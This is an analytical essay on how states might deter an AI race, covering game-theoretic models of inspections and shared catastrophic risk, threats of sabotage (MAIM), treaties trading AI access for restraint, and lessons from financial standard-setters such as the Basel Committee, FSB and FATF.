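To deter cheating, the penalty has to be at least twice the gain from cheating if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and at least five times the gain if they catch only one in five.

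The simplest penalty is for the rival to start racing again. A state that cheats then gets 2 instead of 4, so inspectors have to detect at least half of all violations, and early enough for the rival to catch up. If they are less reliable than that, the treaty needs a further penalty.

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds the cost of inspections to a similar game. With its payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, although a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Secret projects get faster as the world adds compute, so inspectors have to detect them sooner. After about 19 months, the inspections cost more than the states gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of inspections extends this period to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement not worth signing.

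The payoffs in that model are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. Its finding that agreements are harder to sustain between close rivals is more robust. A state that is six months behind and has less compute than the leader needs 12 months to catch up in secret. With equal compute it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### When racing endangers both sides

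Racing may also risk a disaster that hurts both states, such as a loss of control over AI. Suppose this risk lowers each state's expected payoff by c in every outcome except mutual restraint.

If c is 2, a state whose rival shows restraint gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by cheating, so restraint makes sense even without inspectors. But if the rival races, the state gets −1 by holding back and 0 by racing. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and conclude that cooperation is achievable. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived danger is greater than the advantage of being first, but they caution that states may still race.

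The greater the danger, the less a state needs to trust its rival. A state should hold back if q × c is at least 1, where q is the probability it assigns to its rival holding back and c is the danger. With a danger of 2, it needs to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, and with a danger of 5, at least 20 per cent.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about a race that has already begun. If its rival is certain to race, a state bears the same danger, an average loss of c, whether or not it joins in. Racing then yields 2 − c and holding back yields 1 − c, so racing is better however large c is. Tan therefore expects that even a serious accident would not stop the race. But this result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it adds more than 1 to each state's average loss, a state does better by holding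 back even when its rival races.

Tan suggests making the winner share its prize. If a state that races alone in the original game had to give 1.5 of its payoff to the other state, both would get 2.5, and holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But a state that had just won the race would have little reason to share.

The danger of a financial crisis may be too small, or too unevenly spread, to restrain states by itself. A crisis would hurt both the United States and China, but a government that expected its rival to suffer more might see it as an advantage.

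### Trading access to AI for restraint

A treaty can increase the penalty for cheating by giving members benefits that cheaters would lose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with nuclear energy, and an AI treaty could offer frontier models, chips or help repairing banks' software. A country without frontier developers would gain a lot from this and give up little. The United States and China already have their own models, so the offer would hardly influence them.

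The offer also works only if members that comply can count on keeping their access. Suppose access is worth 4 to a country and inspectors catch 30 per cent of cheats. The country then expects to lose 1.2 by cheating, which is enough to deter it. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that the supplier will cut it off anyway, it expects to lose only 0.6, which is not enough. The American order of June 2026 cut off allies that had broken no agreement, so governments would probably want guaranteed access, or suppliers in more than one country.

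Sanctions can add to the penalty. The UN Security Council can impose them on any state, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution against themselves. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way round the veto. If one of the parties reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, and Iran still did not let inspectors check its enriched uranium.

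Sanctions against a very large economy could also cause the kind of crisis that Lagarde wants to prevent. If Western governments cut China's biggest banks off from dollar payments, foreign companies and banks awaiting money from them could run short of cash. Beijing would know this and might doubt that the West would carry out the threat.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members and later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Nearly every country joined. But chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell, whereas a state that gave up frontier AI would have no comparable substitute.

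### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that might let one state dominate the others with superintelligence. The rivals might begin in secret, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

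States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as an example and notes that a stable balance would require each side to be able to see and damage the other's projects.

Critics doubt that states could see enough of a rival's AI research to know when to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI takes over research gradually, so it is hard to identify the moment when a developer crosses the line. By the time research is fully automated, it may be too late to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They add that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would lead to nuclear retaliation, yet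 no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice a blackout, but a foreign government might not notice a change in how a laboratory does its research.

The threat of sabotage may also be too weak. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, and an AI developer can restore a saved copy of its model after an attack. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as it would if a rival destroyed it. If so, the threat gives the state little reason to stop.

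That argument leaves out the money a state loses when its equipment is destroyed. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability s, and success removes the advantage from cheating and destroys investments worth k. The payoff from cheating is 4 if the sabotage fails and 3 − k if it succeeds, so the threat deters cheating if s × (1 + k) is at least 1. If sabotage works half the time, the destroyed investments have to be worth at least as much as the advantage the state hoped to gain. A spoiled training run is unlikely to cost that much, but a bombed data centre might, so MAIM may depend on its most violent threats.

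Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection. They also argue that a race to superintelligence would invite attacks in any case, and that agreed steps, regular talks and inspections would make those attacks less likely to escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions that if developers protect their projects well enough against hackers and saboteurs, missiles are the only threat left.

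For banks, MAIM could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. The data centres that states would sabotage may also run fraud checks for banks, and lenders may hold the buildings and chips as security for loans. MIRI thinks an effective threat would probably have to extend to targets unrelated to AI, and a rival's payment system would be an obvious choice. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But weak security may let in thieves as well as saboteurs, and the thieves could sell a model to criminals.

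Other RAND researchers would rather make losing the race less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that states become more resilient, so that they have less reason to attack a leading rival. In finance, that would mean the separate backups and recovery plans that regulators already want for other reasons.

### How financial standards work without a treaty

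Financial regulators have a similar incentive problem. A country that lets its banks hold less capital can attract business from abroad, while other countries bear part of the cost if those banks fail. Regulators have dealt with this mostly through standards that have no legal force.

The Basel Committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU. It dates from 1974, when the German bank Herstatt failed after receiving payments from foreign banks but before paying them the dollars it owed. Members agree on minimum standards by consensus, and each then writes them into its own law. Supervisors from other countries review the result. The committee's first capital standard, from 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

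The G20 countries created the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis. It coordinates the work of the Basel Committee and similar bodies, looks for gaps between their rules and reviews how members apply them. It also publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and regulators require those banks to hold extra capital.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and its regional partners apply the same standards in most other countries. Experts from other countries examine a country's laws and how well they work in practice. If they find serious weaknesses, the FATF can put the country on its "grey list", which means the country has agreed to fix them by a deadline and is under closer monitoring (FATF, 2026). A separate blacklist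 covers the most serious cases.

The FATF can't fine anyone, so its lists depend on foreign banks, which check payments to and from a listed country more carefully or stop handling them. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* estimates that grey-listing reduces the flow of banking and investment money into a country by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of its quarterly output. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large fall.

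A country can get off the FATF's grey list by reforming. On 30 October 2026 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from it, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on its blacklist.

### Where these bodies failed

Standards can be wrong even when countries follow them. In June 2007, British supervisors allowed the bank Northern Rock to calculate its own capital needs under the second Basel standard. The bank calculated that it had more capital than it needed, so it announced a higher dividend in July. In September, depositors were queuing to withdraw their money.

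Powerful members can also ignore the reviews. In 2014 the Basel Committee's reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept most of the exceptions they had criticised. American regulators exempted Silicon Valley Bank from the international liquidity standard, which the committee wrote for large international banks. When Credit Suisse was near failure in 2023, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using the emergency plan it had prepared under FSB standards.

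The FATF has had similar trouble. Denmark was a member in good standing while about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank between 2007 and 2015. In 2016, FATF evaluators gave the United States their lowest mark for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the country never went on the grey list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

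North Korea is on the blacklist but has continued to build nuclear weapons. It has also turned to stealing, and in February 2025 its hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. Exclusion from the financial system works best on countries that still have a lot of legitimate business to lose.

### Proposals to copy the method for AI

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "technoprudential" approach, named after macroprudential policy, which is regulation aimed at the stability of the whole financial system. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), would watch for dangers from AI and coordinate national responses. AI companies would help write the rules. Bremmer and Suleyman also proposed arms control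 talks between the United States and China and a scientific panel to establish the facts.

An expert board could update its standards much faster than governments could amend a treaty. But the Financial Stability Board relies on national supervisors who can already give banks orders, and few countries have comparable authority over AI developers. Companies that help write the rules may also weaken them, as banks did when they persuaded regulators to let them use their own risk models.

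Robert Trager and co-authors proposed something closer to the FATF in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organisation would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's laws and enforcement met common standards. Certified countries would stop buying goods that uncertified countries had made with AI, and would stop selling those countries chips and other AI supplies.

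Countries that stayed out or cheated would lose trade with members, and the loss would grow as more countries joined. If a country sold members $50 billion of goods a year and a tenth of them involved AI, it would risk losing $5 billion in annual sales. Customs officers would struggle to identify these goods, though, because a shirt looks the same whether a person or a model designed it. Controls on chips would be easier to apply. The plan leaves out military AI, and certification would not stop a criminal from downloading an open-weight model published in an uncertified country.

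Financial regulators could add a penalty by requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to AI developers in uncertified countries. If this raised the interest rate on $50 billion of debt by one percentage point, the developers would pay $500 million more each year. That might change the plans of a private company short of money, but it would have little effect on one that could borrow from state-owned banks at home.

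### What governments wanted in late 2026

On 17 June, the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies issued a statement from their summit at Évian in France. Breeden quotes the passage on AI, in which the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks with supervisors, financial firms and technology companies. They also ask the G7's cyber experts to share more information and identify best practices. The passage places no limits on AI models, and China is not a member of the G7.

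In early November, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, however, he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. In terms of the game, his condition about China is that of a state that will hold back only if its rival does. His objection to robust regulation makes it hard to see how either state could be sure the other was holding back.

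China has asked for more international cooperation on AI, but mainly on sharing the technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai, and warned against AI being confined to a few countries and companies. China's draft export controls of October 2026 show that it is also willing to restrict some AI technology on terms it sets itself. A treaty that offered access to AI in return for restraint would fit these aims better than one that only imposed limits.

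Georgieva's warning in June had been as stark as Lagarde's, but by the autumn she favoured a lighter approach. At the IMF's annual meetings in October, she said that industry self-regulation was appropriate because governments were not well placed to oversee a constantly changing sector, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026). She wanted society to have a say, and the countries with the biggest AI sectors, including the United States, China and India, to take part. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on the same panel that testing should not be completely voluntary.

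Under self-regulation, companies face much the same problem as states, since a developer that tests carefully may lose customers to one that doesn't. Common testing standards would reduce that problem if governments enforced them. Bailey said at the same meetings that he was more optimistic than a month earlier about countries agreeing on such standards.

### Speed, rival powers and financial risks

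A treaty would probably take years to negotiate, while states could threaten sabotage immediately. The time needed to set financial standards varies a lot. The FATF published its first recommendations within a year of its creation, but the Basel Committee took 14 years to produce its first capital standard.

| | Treaty that trades access for restraint | Threatened sabotage | Standards, peer review and market pressure |
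|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years | Immediate | Months to agree, often years to apply |
| United States and China | Only if both join, and both are hard to punish | Both, if each can see and damage the other's projects | Both take part in the financial bodies, but pressure on them is weak |
| AI-enabled attacks on banks | Could delay the spread of new hacking models | Does little about criminals and could lead to attacks on banks | Could improve defences and recovery |
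| Failure of a shared AI provider | Helps only if it guarantees access | Could cause a failure | Could require backups and joint tests |
| AI agents selling or withdrawing together | Little effect | Little effect | Could limit borrowing and vary the agents' triggers |
| Debt and share prices in the AI boom | Strict limits could set off a fall | An attack could set off a fall | Could make lenders disclose exposures and hold more capital |

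Standards suit most of the financial risks best, because supervisors already have authority over the banks and many of the funds involved. Supervisors would still have to write much stricter standards than the FSB's 12 voluntary practices. The main exception is cyberattacks, because supervisors can make banks harder to attack but can't keep a new hacking model away from attackers.

States could also combine these methods. Agreed tests for hacking ability would help bank supervisors now, and states would need such tests under a later treaty to decide which models to restrict. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will accept inspections without the pressure of possible sabotage. Testing standards require much less of states than inspections of secret projects do, so governments may agree to them without that pressure, as they did with bank capital standards in 1988.
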